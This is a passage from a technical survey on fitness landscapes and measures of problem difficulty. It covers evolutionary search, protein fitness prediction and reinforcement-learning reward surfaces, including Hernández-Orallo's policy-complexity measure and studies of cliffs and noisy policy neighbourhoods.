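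Plotting fitness against distance does not help here. Quick and colleagues point out that many functions share the same plot, and that most of these are neither ridge functions nor easy to optimise. The plot shows how many strings at each distance have each score, but not which of them are neighbours. Moving the score of one path string to another string with the same number of 1s breaks the path but does not change the plot.

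### Epistasis variance

Yuval Davidor proposed a measure that does not need the optimum. It compares the fitness function with the best guess that treats every bit as independent. Pelikan (2011), in *Analysis of Epistasis Correlation on NK Landscapes with Nearest-Neighbor Interactions*, gives the calculation for any set of N strings:

1. For each position i and each value v of its bit, take the average fitness of the strings with that value and subtract the overall average. This is the bit's contribution, f_i(v).
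2. Predict each string's fitness as the overall average plus the contributions of its bits.
3. Square the prediction errors, average them over the N strings and take the square root.

For the two-bit function that scores 0, 4, 1 and 9 on 00, 10, 01 and 11, the Walsh expansion in the section on interactions gave the average, 3.5, and the two bits' contributions, 3 and 1.5 in size. These predict scores of −1, 5, 2 and 8, so every error is 1 in size and the epistasis variance is 1.

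The examples of magnitude, simple sign and reciprocal sign epistasis all have an epistasis variance of exactly 1, although the two sign examples are harder to climb. Squaring the errors discards their sign, so the measure does not show whether an interaction helps or hurts.

The value also doubles if every score doubles. Epistasis correlation avoids this because it is the correlation between true and predicted fitness, which is 1 for a function without interactions and 0 for one where single bits have no predictive value. It distinguishes the three examples, with values of 0.96, 0.85 and 0.58, but is much less informative on other functions. The table gives epistasis correlation and fitness distance correlation for ten-bit versions of functions from this and earlier sections. Where several strings tie for best, distance is measured to the nearest one.

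| Function | Fitness distance correlation | Epistasis correlation | Randomized local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneMax | −1 | 1 | 22 steps |
| 99 to the power of the number of 1s | −0.11 | 0.11 | 22 steps |
| Parity | −1 | 0 | at most 1 step |
| Ridge | 0.77 | 0.77 | at most about 120 steps |
| Needle | −0.10 | 0.10 | about 1,180 steps |
| Trap | 0.98 | 0.98 | almost always stuck |

The power function and the needle are nearly identical on both measures, but the power function takes 22 steps and the needle takes more than a thousand. The trap has almost no epistasis by this count, because a straight line exactly fits all of its 1,024 strings except the optimum.

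The power function ranks strings exactly as OneMax does, so part of the trouble with it is its scale. *A comparison of predictive measures of problem difficulty in evolutionary algorithms* constructs a measure that such rescaling does not affect. Replacing scores with ranks also removes the effect of rescaling and would give the power function a fitness distance correlation of −1, but it does not help with the trap or the needle.

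Artificial functions like these may make the measures look worse than they are. Pelikan therefore calculated epistasis correlation for 250,000 random NK landscapes in which each bit interacts with its nearest neighbours. With more partners per bit, landscapes had lower correlations and took longer to solve, as expected. Longer strings also made the problems harder, but the correlation hardly changed. Among landscapes of the same size and type, harder ones tended to have lower correlations, but this difference shrank as the number of partners grew. With five or six partners, the harder landscapes sometimes had higher correlations, at least for a search method that learns which bits interact. The measure therefore separates broad classes of problem better than it separates individual problems.

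Precise values also take a lot of computation. Pelikan scored at least ten million strings per landscape to keep the error at about 0.1%. A rough estimate needs far fewer, but it would make the already small differences within a class harder to detect.

In *Epistasis Variance*, Davidor held that too little interaction between genes, as well as too much, reduces a genetic algorithm's relative efficiency. In *Advanced Neighborhoods and Problem Difficulty Measures*, Hauschild and Pelikan trace part of the general mismatch between measured and actual difficulty to the neighbourhoods that most measures assume, the same weakness that Altenberg exploited.

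### Why no cheap measure works on every problem

The expected number of evaluations an algorithm needs on a function is a perfect measure of difficulty, but it is hard to calculate without running the algorithm. In *A Note on Problem Difficulty Measures in Black-Box Optimization*, He, Reeves, Witt and Yao (2007) formally define difficulty measures and classify the ways of computing them as exact or approximate. They call a computation predictive if its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem. They prove that no predictive computation of either kind exists in general if standard assumptions of complexity theory hold.

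A similar construction shows why. It uses a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables and strings of 2n bits. The first half of a string assigns values to the variables, and the second half is padding. A string's score is the number of 1s it contains, except that a string scores 2n + 1 if its first half satisfies the formula and its second half is all 0s.

- If no assignment satisfies the formula, the function is OneMax, and the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm needs on the order of n log n steps.
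- If some assignment does, the algorithm almost certainly climbs to the all-1s string, and must then flip all n padding bits at once. That takes at least (2n)^n steps on average, or 10^100 for n = 50.

Even a very crude difficulty estimate could tell these cases apart, and so decide whether the formula has a solution. This is the satisfiability problem, and most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method solves every instance of it. The argument holds even if the estimate is computed using the program that calculates the scores.

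The result concerns measures that must work for all functions, so it does not rule out measures that need little computation on restricted families. For example, if a function is known to have no interactions, n + 1 evaluations are enough to find its optimum, and predicting its difficulty is trivial. The practical question is therefore how similar a new problem is to problems whose behaviour researchers already know.

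### Many features and a learned predictor

Algorithm selection answers that question statistically:

1. Assemble a set of training problems and several algorithms, and run every algorithm on every problem.
2. Score a sample of candidates from each problem and compute features from the sample, such as autocorrelation, the share of neighbours with equal fitness, or how well a simple formula fits the scores.
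3. Train a model to predict from the features which algorithm will perform best.
4. For a new problem, draw a sample, compute the same features and run the algorithm that the model picks.

If one feature fails, it matters less here because the model can weigh it against others. The standard package, flacco, computes more than 300 features. Ombaso, Bosman and colleagues (2026) object in *A Flexible and Generic Approach for Explainable Landscape Analysis* that this has shifted the field from understanding problems to black-box prediction. They point out that it is now hard to state which features distinguish problems with many plateaus from those with few. Their toolbox, pyXla, offers only 16 features, each with a plot, and accepts whatever data the user has, even if that is only a list of scores.

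To calculate fitness distance correlation, pyXla uses the best sampled candidate in place of the unknown optimum. On 14-bit NK landscapes with one, two and four interaction partners, the values were 0.42, 0.28 and 0.10. Positive values are favourable because the toolbox minimises. The correlation falls as the number of partners increases, as expected, but the sample contained all 16,384 strings, including the true optimum, so this test doesn't show how well the method works when the optimum is unknown.

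When only part of the space has been sampled, using the best sampled string in place of the optimum can reverse the answer. A random sample of 100 strings from the ten-bit trap misses the all-1s string about nine times in ten. The best sampled string then usually has one or two 1s. The correlation between fitness and distance from that string is about −0.8 or −0.6 respectively, with higher fitness counting as better, so the problem looks straightforward. The true value, measured from the all-1s string, is 0.98. No other feature of the sample would correct the mistake, because a function rewarding only 0s would produce the same sample. A learned predictor could choose between the two functions only by which it expects to be more common.

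How a sample is drawn matters as well as its size. Ombaso and colleagues analysed a neural network with nine parameters that learns the exclusive-or of two inputs. The correlation between error and distance was almost perfect when they sampled the points that gradient descent visited during training, but only 0.09 when they drew parameters at random. They take the difference to mean that gradient information makes good solutions easy to find. But a training run that steadily reduces the error while moving towards its final point will produce a high correlation almost automatically, so the high correlation reflects the path that training took more than the landscape.

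*A Survey of Advances in Landscape Analysis for Optimisation* describes more ways that landscape features can be unreliable. The number of samples needed to estimate a feature can grow with the number of local optima, which the user does not know. Some features change abruptly when the function is moved within the search space, and many also change when its scores are shifted or rescaled. Noise in the scores distorts some features in ways that are hard to correct. If the user replaces a slow fitness function with a faster approximation, the features reflect the approximation more than the original.

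### What the features explain in biology

The largest recent test comes from biology, where the competing methods are mostly models that predict a variant's fitness from its sequence. Huang and colleagues note that the model with the best average on the 217 protein tasks of the ProteinGym benchmark ranks first on only 14 of them, and that 44 of the 89 models rank first on at least one. To find out why no single model dominates, they computed 20 landscape features for more than 5,300 measured landscapes.

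On 155 landscapes in which every variant had been measured, half of the landscape features had an absolute rank correlation above 0.6 with the accuracy of Evo2, a model trained on DNA sequences. Evo2 was less accurate on landscapes that were rugged, had many plateaus, or had frequent reciprocal sign epistasis. Fitness distance correlation was also informative, despite its failures on artificial functions. Leading protein models did well where it was below −0.5 and poorly where it was higher.

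The features also helped to choose between models with similar average performance. VenusREM and ProSST, which predict fitness without training on the task at hand, each did better than the other on about half of the protein tasks. ProSST tended to be better when less than 10% of the sampled interactions were reciprocal sign epistasis, and VenusREM was consistently better above 15%. Both beat Kermut, a model trained on measured examples, only when fitness distance correlation was near −0.7. On one landscape with a fitness distance correlation of 0.23, the rank correlation between predicted and true fitness was 0.53 higher for Kermut than for VenusREM. These comparisons cover at most 49 of the 217 landscapes, because Huang and colleagues excluded the 168 that contain only single mutations.

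They also tested search methods on 20 protein landscapes with three or four varying positions. The simplest form of directed evolution, in which researchers repeatedly keep the best mutant, came close to the best variant on smooth landscapes and did worse on rugged ones with much epistasis. More advanced methods, which use a trained model to choose the next variants, were less affected by ruggedness and epistasis. A laboratory that expected a rugged landscape would therefore have a reason to use a more advanced method.

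However, the features in this experiment came from landscapes with nearly every variant already measured. Three positions with 20 possible amino acids at each give 8,000 variants, and once these are measured, the best one is known. Huang and colleagues also tested incomplete data on an artificial landscape of 32,768 variants. With a sample of 1,804, the share of reciprocal sign epistasis was 0.182 instead of 0.189, while fitness distance correlation moved from −0.03 to −0.08. Features based on small groups of neighbours may therefore be usable before a search begins, although this sample consisted of mutants of the best variant, which nobody would know at that stage.

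## What changes when the searcher is an agent that collects reward and has no final goal?

The parcel-moving robot from the first section never produces a finished solution. One policy can only earn more or less reward than another, and running one policy may change the warehouse in which the next one runs. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, compared evolutionary search with reward-driven agents and thought the evolutionary notions were worth learning from, but found it unclear how to transfer the fitness landscape to agents.

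### Three differences and what they affect

In evolutionary computation, a solution is usually something that achieves the problem's goal. Hernández-Orallo's agents run for a long time, possibly forever, and are judged only by their aggregated reward, such as the average per step. Evolutionary search also has an operator that determines which solutions are neighbours, while an agent may revise its policy in any number of ways. Many evolutionary methods fix the length of a solution, but a policy can be a program of any length.

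Each of the classic notions therefore needs a new definition:

- To measure ruggedness, someone first has to decide which policies are neighbours. Changing one instruction in a program may alter the agent's action at every step, and the return adds up all those changes.
- A needle in a haystack was a single string. Many programs produce the same behaviour, so for an agent the needle is a set of policies, and its size depends on how many ways the policy language has of writing that behaviour.
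- A single path can now mean two things. It can be a chain of ever better policies for a search to climb, or a chain of correct actions for the agent to take, like a corridor in a maze. An environment with only one rewarding sequence of actions can still be easy to learn.
- For deception without a final goal, the question is whether the misleading signal leads to a return that is too low to accept.
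- Epistasis is an interaction between positions, but in a program of variable length, inserting an instruction shifts all the later ones, so positions have no fixed meaning. The interacting parts could be instructions or the agent's responses to particular observations, and the amount of interaction depends on that choice.
- Building blocks have the same problem. A routine such as "return to the charger" could take the place of a schema, but its average return depends on how one weights the infinitely many policies that contain it.

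### A solution becomes a good enough return

Without a goal, "solving" the problem has to mean earning enough, and someone must decide how much is enough. Hernández-Orallo measures this from the best return that any tested policy has earned, R_max, and the average over the tested policies, R_mean. With a tolerance γ between 0 and 1, a policy is acceptable if its return is at least

R_mean + (1 − γ) · (R_max − R_mean).

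When the tolerance γ is 0, only the best known return counts as success, while at γ = 1 an average return is enough. In Goldberg's deceptive three-bit function, the average score is 15, the best string scores 30, and the string that misleads the search scores 28. Once γ reaches 2/15, or about 13%, a score of 28 is acceptable, so a search that climbs to either peak succeeds and the deception does no harm.

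In *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014), Hernández-Orallo does not require an agent to get the best return, because that return may be hard to calculate and any small mistake would disqualify an otherwise excellent agent. A much simpler policy may also earn almost as much as the best one. In *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015), he argues that difficulty makes no sense without a threshold. For example, the difficulty of Pac-Man depends on how many points the player has to score.

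### The combination lock

An agent learns from more than its reward. The standard illustration is the combination lock, which *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces back at least to Koenig and Simmons. In the version in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), one action at each step leads to the next step and another ends the episode (the current attempt). The agent earns a reward only if it chooses correctly at every step.

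Suppose the lock has 20 steps. A blind search that tries whole sequences and sees only the reward faces 2^20 = 1,048,576 sequences. This is the needle problem again. An agent that notices when an episode ends can do much better:

1. It replays the actions that it already knows to be right.
2. At the first unknown step, it tries either action.
3. If the episode continues, that action was right, and the agent goes on to the next step.
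4. If the episode ends, the other action must be right, and the agent uses it next time.

The agent fails at most one episode at each step, so it opens the lock by episode 21 at the latest. About half of its guesses are right, so on average it fails ten times and succeeds in episode 11.

The agent gains this advantage from the length of each episode, which shows how many of its choices were right before the first mistake. That number is the LeadingOnes score of the sequence. A landscape that records only the return of each policy omits this information, so it is a needle in a haystack. With K actions per step and H steps, the same method needs at most H · (K − 1) + 1 episodes.

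Hernández-Orallo describes the general effect in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*. If a task has two parts whose solutions take L_1 and L_2 bits to write down, a search for both at once may have to consider 2^(L_1 + L_2) possibilities. If the agent gets a signal about each part, it can search them separately and consider only 2^(L_1) + 2^(L_2). For two ten-bit parts, the total falls from more than a million to 2,048.

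### When the lock is a needle again

The agent loses this advantage if it cannot recognise a dead end. If a wrong action leads to states that look the same as those a right action leads to, and every episode lasts 20 steps, the agent learns nothing until the final reward and again has to search among more than a million action sequences.

*Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a problem that is hard mainly because the agent must learn to recognise its state. The "diabolical" lock has 100 steps with ten actions each. A right action leads at random to one of two good states, each with its own right action, so the agent cannot replay a fixed sequence of actions. The agent receives high-dimensional observations and is not told which state it is in. Random actions reach the best reward with probability 10^−100. If the agent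 could recognise every state, each failure would rule out one action in one of 200 states, and it would need at most 1,801 episodes.

Chance makes failures less informative. In the lock that *ReversedQ* (2026) uses, even the right action sometimes sends the agent to a state it cannot leave, so a failure does not prove that the action was wrong. If right actions failed one time in ten, an agent that knew a whole 20-step code would still open the lock only 12% of the time. If the code changed after every episode, remembering its first steps would not help in the next one.

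The agent's learning rule can also fail to use the information. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the future reward for each action in each state. In the example in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, all estimates start at zero and the agent explores by occasionally acting at random. Until it opens the lock by luck, every reward is zero and no estimate changes, even though the agent passes through informative states. The number of episodes needed to open the lock therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps. The difficulty of a lock thus depends on the agent's memory and learning rule as well as on the environment.

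### One life without restarts

The agent that opens the lock within 21 episodes also has to be able to start again after a wrong action. If it can't, its chance of opening the lock is one in 1,048,576, and no learning method improves the odds.

For an agent with a single unbroken life, a bad policy can spoil everything that comes after it. Evolutionary algorithms rarely face this problem, because they evaluate each candidate afresh. Testing a bad string uses one evaluation and doesn't change the score of any other string. Suppose an agent has a machine with two levers. The left one gives 0.5 points per pull. The right one is equally likely to give 1 point on every pull or to break the machine for good on the first.

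- With restarts, the agent tries the right lever once and then uses the better one. In the long run it earns 1 point per pull half of the time and 0.5 otherwise, or 0.75 on average.
- Without restarts, trying the right lever leads to 1 point per pull or to nothing, with equal probability. The average is 0.5, the same as never trying it.

The levers are the same in both cases, so evaluating from a fresh start makes the environment look better than it is for an agent that cannot restart.

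An environment is ergodic if the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Hernández-Orallo notes in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* that tasks are usually not ergodic, and that animals and some AI systems cannot be reset between trials. A policy's return then depends on what ran before it, so policies have no fixed fitness and the search has no fixed landscape.

In 2013 he listed four ways to evaluate a set of policies: start afresh for each one, take some random actions before each one, run them one after another in random order without a reset, or run them one after another from shortest to longest. He considered the fresh start unrealistic but tested it as a comparison for running the policies one after another without a reset.

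### Difficulty from a distribution of policies

Hernández-Orallo's own proposal does not use neighbours at all. It measures how long a random search that favours simple policies would take to find an acceptable return:

1. Write many policies in a fixed language and estimate how short a description each one has, for example by compressing its program.
2. Run each policy and record its return.
3. Draw policies at random without replacement, giving a policy with a description of K bits a weight of 2^−K.
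4. For a given tolerance, find the smallest number of draws, N, that has at least an even chance of including an acceptable policy.
5. The difficulty is log_2 N, so one more unit means twice as many draws.

Four policies are enough for an example.

| Policy | Description in bits | Weight | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | 0.2 |
| B | 2 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 1/8 | 0.6 |
| D | 3 | 1/8 | 0.3 |

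The average return is 0.4 and the best is 0.6. With no tolerance, only C is acceptable. Two draws include C with probability 31% and three with probability 60%, so N is 3 and the difficulty is 1.58. With a tolerance of 50%, the threshold falls to 0.5, so B is also acceptable. One draw succeeds with probability 37.5% and two with probability 80%, so the difficulty is 1.

The same calculation in reverse gives the environment response curve, which shows the return that a given amount of search can reach. In the example, a difficulty of 1 corresponds to a return of 0.5, and 1.58 to a return of 0.6. Hernández-Orallo adapted the curve from item response theory, in which psychologists plot the chance of a correct answer against a person's ability. He treats difficulty as the ability an agent needs. Where the curve is steep, a small difference in ability makes a large difference in return, so the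 environment distinguishes agents well.

Hernández-Orallo measures the complexity of policies instead of environments because a complex environment can be easy. For example, an environment might show the agent unpredictable bits and reward it for repeating each one. Neither the bits nor the actions that earn the reward have a short description, but the best policy is to copy each bit. He also proves that, if computing time doesn't count, the simplest best policy is at most slightly more complex than the environment. This is because one can always describe a best policy by describing the environment and adding an instruction to simulate it and choose the actions that earn the most reward.

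### The cellular-automaton experiment

Hernández-Orallo tested the proposal on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At each step, a fixed rule sets every cell from its own value and its two neighbours' values. There are 256 possible rules. Under rule 110, for instance, a cell becomes 1 unless all three values are equal or only the left neighbour is 1.

The agent occupied one cell in a ring of 21. It saw three cells, could move one cell left or right, and could rewrite the cell it was on. At each step, it received a reward of 1/4 for each 1 next to it, 1/8 for each 1 two cells away, and so on, but nothing for a 1 in its own cell. The agent therefore had to leave 1s around itself and could not win outright. Its return was its average reward over 300 steps.

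The policies were random programs of 1 to 20 instructions, in a language with six kinds of instruction. Hernández-Orallo ran 1,900 of them without a reset between policies, along with 100 agents that acted at random, and then repeated the experiment with 9,500 programs. The table shows the results for four rules, with the smaller sample first in each cell.

| Rule | Best return | Difficulty, no tolerance | Difficulty, 10% tolerance | Difficulty, 25% tolerance |
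|---|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | 0.97, 0.99 | 4.88, 5.44 | 4.01, 4.13 | 3.55, 3.68 |
| 110 | 0.74, 0.81 | 8.90, 12.42 | 7.74, 10.01 | 3.10, 8.87 |
| 122 | 0.80, 0.82 | 8.01, 8.73 | 7.91, 8.47 | 7.38, 7.55 |
| 164 | 0.50, 0.50 | 8.81, 10.54 | 8.34, 9.41 | 8.34, 9.39 |

With 1,900 policies, rule 110 was the hardest of the four without tolerance and the easiest at 25% tolerance. Its difficulty fell from 8.90 (about 480 draws) to 3.10 (about nine draws). With 9,500 policies, it fell only from 12.42 (about 5,500 draws) to 8.87 (about 470 draws), and rule 110 was no longer the easiest at 25%.

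The likely reason is that the larger sample contained a better policy. The best known return rose from 0.74 to 0.81, while the average barely changed. This raised the threshold at 25% tolerance from about 0.70 to 0.75, which is higher than any return in the smaller sample. The 3.10 therefore measured how easily a search could reach a return that later turned out to be mediocre. Any tolerance relative to the best known return has this weakness, because finding a better policy raises the threshold and can make the same problem appear harder.

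Hernández-Orallo concluded that the difficulty values were robust and convergent, especially at tolerances of 5% and 10%. This is reasonable for rules 184 and 122, but for rule 110 the difficulty at those tolerances rose by more than two units, or more than four times as many draws. The complexity of the simplest best policy was even less stable. For rule 110 it was 7 with the smaller sample, 15 with the larger one, and only 3 when each policy started afresh.

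Earlier policies can lower the returns of later ones when the environment is not reset between them. For rule 164, the average return was 0.12 when each policy started afresh and 0.06 when they ran one after another. For rule 122, the worst return fell from 0.30 to 0, while returns for rule 110 hardly changed. Hernández-Orallo suspected that some policies under rule 164 left the ring with so few 1s that later ones could not easily recover. The damage was probably not permanent, because an isolated 1 survives under this rule and an agent can write new ones, but each policy had only 300 steps to do so.

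He also found that the returns of the random-acting agents were packed closely together, so they gave little information about an environment. The visual complexity of an automaton's patterns did not predict its difficulty either. Studies that compressed the patterns had ranked the four rules 164, 184, 122, 110 from simplest to most complex, but the order of difficulty without tolerance was 184, 122, 164, 110. Four rules are too few to establish how weak the relationship is, but the copying example shows that it can fail.

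### Why he set landscapes aside

Hernández-Orallo sketched a landscape of policies encoded as binary strings, where two strings are neighbours if adding or removing one bit turns one into the other. Strings that encode the same policy count as one point, and each point has an estimated return. An agent that improves a good policy instead of starting again could climb this landscape.

He decided against it because he saw no principled way to turn the graph into a measure of difficulty. One could use the length of the shortest path that never goes downhill, the result of a breadth-first search with or without backtracking, or any of infinitely many other heuristics, and averaging over all of them would be infeasible. The graph would also change with the encoding of the policies. Description length depends less on the encoding, since switching between two general programming languages changes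 it by at most a constant.

The drawback of his measure is that it ignores whatever a search could learn from partial success. Suppose someone shuffles the returns among policies with the same description length. The measured difficulty stays the same at every tolerance, because the draws depend only on description length and return. But if the original landscape had a smooth slope to the best policy, the shuffle could destroy it, and a learner that improves its current policy step by step would then find the problem much harder.

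Hernández-Orallo acknowledged that it is debatable whether a learner explores so blindly. He suggested adapting the measure to particular families of heuristics, which would connect it to research on what makes problems hard for evolutionary search.

### Costs and later versions

Computing the difficulty requires running many policies. This took minutes on a personal computer for the small automata, but Hernández-Orallo warned that the computation may grow exponentially with richer environments and policy languages. No program can calculate the exact length of the shortest description, so researchers must approximate it. That length can also differ between two languages by up to a constant, which can matter a great deal when the programs are short, as they were in his experiment.

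His earlier C-test, which asks people or machines to continue letter series of known difficulty, shows how much computation it can take to measure difficulty. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* quotes a criticism that establishing the complexity of a single 15-symbol program took more than two trillion program runs. He answers that test designers only have to do this work once, and that psychologists already put a lot of effort into choosing good questions.

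In the same note's simplified measure, returns run from 0 to 1, and a task's difficulty is the length of the shortest policy whose expected return is at least 1 minus the tolerance. An agent whose program is 80 bits long cannot perform acceptably on a task with a difficulty above 80, because its program would then be an acceptable policy of only 80 bits.

This definition still leaves out learning across trials. If the correct choices in a 20-step lock follow no pattern, a policy that contains them needs about 20 bits, although a learning agent can find them within 21 trials. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* therefore also includes policies that remember earlier trials. A policy that learns the lock fails ten times on average, so its average return is 0.9 over 100 trials but only 0.5 over 20. Difficulty thus depends on the number of trials as well as on the tolerance. A policy that lists the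 correct choices may still be shorter for a short lock, but the learning policy is shorter for a long one.

With unlimited trials, a short program that tries every possible policy and keeps the best one would be acceptable on many tasks, because its early failures don't affect an average over infinitely many trials. Hernández-Orallo therefore suggests a finite number of trials.

In *Stochastic Tasks* (2015), he adds the cost of checking that a policy really is good. Difficulty becomes the logarithm of the total number of computing steps, and for a policy of L bits that takes S steps per trial and needs B trials to check, it is

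L + log_2 S + log_2 B.

The number of trials needed to check a policy grows with the variance of the results and shrinks with the square of the gap between its average return and the threshold. Suppose the average is 0.05 above the threshold and the required confidence is 95%. If the results have a standard deviation of 0.5, as when a policy scores 0 or 1 equally often, checking takes about 384 trials. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it takes about 15. For a ten-bit policy that uses 1,024 steps per trial, the difficulty is 28.6 in the first case and 23.9 in the second, although the average return is the same in both.

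Later work estimated difficulty from the results of real agents instead of random programs. *Dual Indicators to Analyse AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) applied item response theory to Atari 2600 games and games from the General Video Game AI competition. This method doesn't require choosing a policy language or searching through programs. But a game's estimated difficulty depends on which agents have played it, and it can change when results from a new kind of agent are added.

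## What do the measured landscapes of reward-driven agents look like?

Hernández-Orallo set landscapes aside partly because a graph of policies changes with how the policies are encoded. Many learning agents now encode their policy as a neural network with a fixed number of weights, so two policies can count as neighbours if their weights differ slightly. Researchers have mapped landscapes for simulated robots, video games and language models by shifting the weights, running the new policy and recording its return. The maps contain many plateaus and sudden drops. It is harder to tell whether the landscapes also contain many separate peaks, because every map covers a tiny part of the space.

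### Reward surfaces of 27 environments

Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Cliff Diving*, mapped the return around trained agents in five simple control tasks, ten simulated robot tasks and twelve Atari games. Their procedure was the same in each environment:

1. Train an agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits how far each update can change the policy, and keep its best version.
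2. Choose two random directions in the space of weights, scaled to the size of the network's own weights.
3. Shift the trained weights along both directions by the amounts on a grid, usually 31 by 31 points.
4. Run the policy at each point for at least 200,000 steps and plot the average return as height.

The simple control tasks produced broad hills that often filled the whole plot. Atari games that often give points had large, smooth hills too, while the landscapes of games that rarely give points looked flat or noisy. In Private Eye, a large region earned nothing, and much higher returns lay far from the trained agent. In Montezuma's Revenge, the standard deviation of the return was on average 5.6 times its mean, compared with 0.14 times for the control task MountainCar. A game that gave a fixed score in 3% of episodes and zero otherwise would have the same ratio as Montezuma's Revenge.

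Sullivan and colleagues trained 18 separate agents in each of four environments and plotted their surfaces, which looked very similar within each environment.

They then looked along the policy gradient, the direction in which training tries to move the weights. In almost every environment, they found some points where the return held steady or rose for a short distance and then dropped sharply, and they called these drops cliffs. To check whether cliffs affect learning, they selected 12 saved agents next to a cliff and 12 that were not, and trained each a little further with PPO and with A2C, an older method that does not limit its updates in the same way. A2C lost 0.3% to 8.5% of its return near cliffs in all eight settings, and gained return elsewhere in seven.

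PPO's return changed by at most 0.4%, both near cliffs and elsewhere. Sullivan and colleagues take this as support for the common view that PPO works well because it avoids cliffs. But PPO also barely improved where there were no cliffs, while A2C gained up to 4.4% there, so the test does not show whether PPO avoids cliffs or just barely moves. Some of the settings were also not well tuned, and it is still unclear how often cliffs harm ordinary training.

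### What a two-dimensional slice can show

These surfaces are slices through a space with thousands or millions of dimensions. If a slice contains a point higher than the trained agent, and the difference is not measurement noise, the agent is not at the highest point in the space. The surfaces for Montezuma's Revenge, Solaris and Venture contained such points.

A slice that shows a single peak is much weaker evidence. Suppose a policy has 100 weights, and moving a distance x from its current point lowers the return by x² along 99 directions but raises it by 10x² along the last one. A random direction mixes all 100, so on average the return changes by (−99 + 10)/100 · x² = −0.89x². Only about one in a hundred random slices contains any uphill direction, and the rest show a smooth hilltop. A valley in a slice is equally inconclusive, because a path may go around it through another dimension,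 as in Wright's adaptive landscape.

The scale of the plot also matters because, as Sullivan and colleagues point out, any continuous drop looks gentle when zoomed in and like a cliff when zoomed out. Researchers also usually centre their slices on policies that training has already found, so the slices give little information about the regions where training fails.

Slices are more useful for comparing encodings around the solutions that a search finds. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) compares optimizing the force at every moment of a simulated body's movement with optimizing the weights of a network that chooses the forces. The landscape for the forces had many more peaks, and it became more rugged or noisier as the movement got longer. The landscape for the network weights had almost spherical hills.

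### Noisy neighbourhoods

A landscape that looks smooth in a coarse plot can still change abruptly between neighbouring policies. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) examined 600 policies for simulated walking and running robots, taken from different stages of training with three standard methods. They made 1,000 variants of each policy, each by applying a training update computed from a different batch of data, and ran every variant for 1,000 time steps. The policies and the simulator were deterministic, so differences in return between variants of a policy came only from small differences in their weights.

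Policies with the same average return had very different neighbourhoods. Nearly every update to some policies gave a similar return, while up to roughly 10% of updates to others cut the return to less than half its most common value. In a one-legged hopping task, a policy from a smooth neighbourhood moved upright and was very stable, while one from a noisy neighbourhood used a curved gait that was sometimes faster but more likely to fail.

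A failing policy usually earned reward at the same rate as a successful neighbour until it made one misstep. The walking robot then fell, which ended the episode, and the running robot got stuck in a position that earned almost nothing. A tiny change to the weights can change hundreds of later rewards because one mistake affects the states that follow.

Rahn and colleagues also tested the large-scale shape of the landscape by averaging the weights of two policies in different proportions. The return usually collapsed along the way between policies from separate training runs, but rarely between policies from the same run, even when hundreds of thousands of updates separated them. A run therefore seems to stay within one connected region. Policies from separate runs may still be connected by a curved path, since averaging tests only the straight line between them.

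Training can reduce the noise without finding a different peak. Rahn and colleagues continued training from existing policies but rejected any update that noticeably lowered the worst returns in the neighbourhood. After only 40 gradient steps, this reduced the risk of sudden failure more than ordinary training did.

*Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2018) finds that choosing actions more randomly can also smooth the landscape, which connects solutions and allows larger updates. The effect depended strongly on the environment. In a simulated running task, policies reached a similar final reward at every level of randomness tested.

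### Classic measures on control tasks

A few researchers have applied the measures from evolutionary computation directly to reward-driven agents. Neri and Turner (2023), in *A Fitness Landscape Analysis Approach for Reinforcement Learning*, measured ruggedness and neutrality for a network that learns to control a coupled inverted pendulum. They studied two configurations of the system. The learner did best with a lot of exploration where the landscape was very rugged, and with less where it was smoother. This matches the advice for rugged bit-string problems, but two configurations are too few to establish a rule. Zhou, Turner and Neri (2024), in *Local Optima Networks for Reinforcement Learning*, later mapped the landscape's peaks for the same task.

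*Fitness Landscape Features and Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning Policy Spaces* (du Preez-Wilkinson and Gallagher, 2020) connects landscape features with reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide an agent. The settings of a learning algorithm also form a landscape, and Mohan, Benjamins and colleagues (2023) find in *AutoRL Hyperparameter Landscapes* that it changes strongly during training. Studies of practical control problems are still rare. El Saliby, Medvet and colleagues note in *Factors Impacting Landscape Ruggedness in Control Problems* that most landscape analysis uses theoretical benchmarks with no direct relevance to robotics.

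### Evolution and wide neighbourhoods

The width of a neighbourhood may matter most when the task keeps changing. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu et al., 2026) compared two evolutionary methods with PPO and several of its variants. The genetic algorithm kept an archive of the best networks and mutated them. The evolution strategy kept a single network, scored many copies of it with random noise added to their weights, and moved the network towards the copies that did well.

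Every run had 20 consecutive tasks. Between tasks, the researchers shifted the agent's observations, changed the physics or level, or reversed the effect of its actions, without signaling the change to the agent. They scored each method by how well it learned each task minus how much of that performance it lost by the end of the run. The evolution strategy significantly outperformed every gradient-based method in 8 of 18 settings, while no gradient-based method outperformed both evolutionary methods in any setting. The genetic algorithm learned new tasks best in 10 settings but forgot more than the evolution strategy in all 18.

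To explain this, Nisioti and colleagues perturbed each solution at random and measured how large the changes had to be before half of the perturbed policies failed the task. The evolution strategy's solutions withstood larger changes than PPO's in every setting. This is plausible because the strategy selects for the average score of noisy copies, so a narrow peak surrounded by failures scores badly. They also measured the share of nearby policies that solved both the current task and the next one. Methods with a larger share balanced learning and remembering better.

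Measuring width with random perturbations could favour methods that learn by random perturbation, so the researchers also measured it along the updates that the gradient-based methods make. PPO's neighbourhood was just as narrow in those directions, and only one variant's was wider, by a factor of about two. The link between shared neighbourhoods and performance is still a correlation, since nobody widened a neighbourhood while keeping everything else the same.

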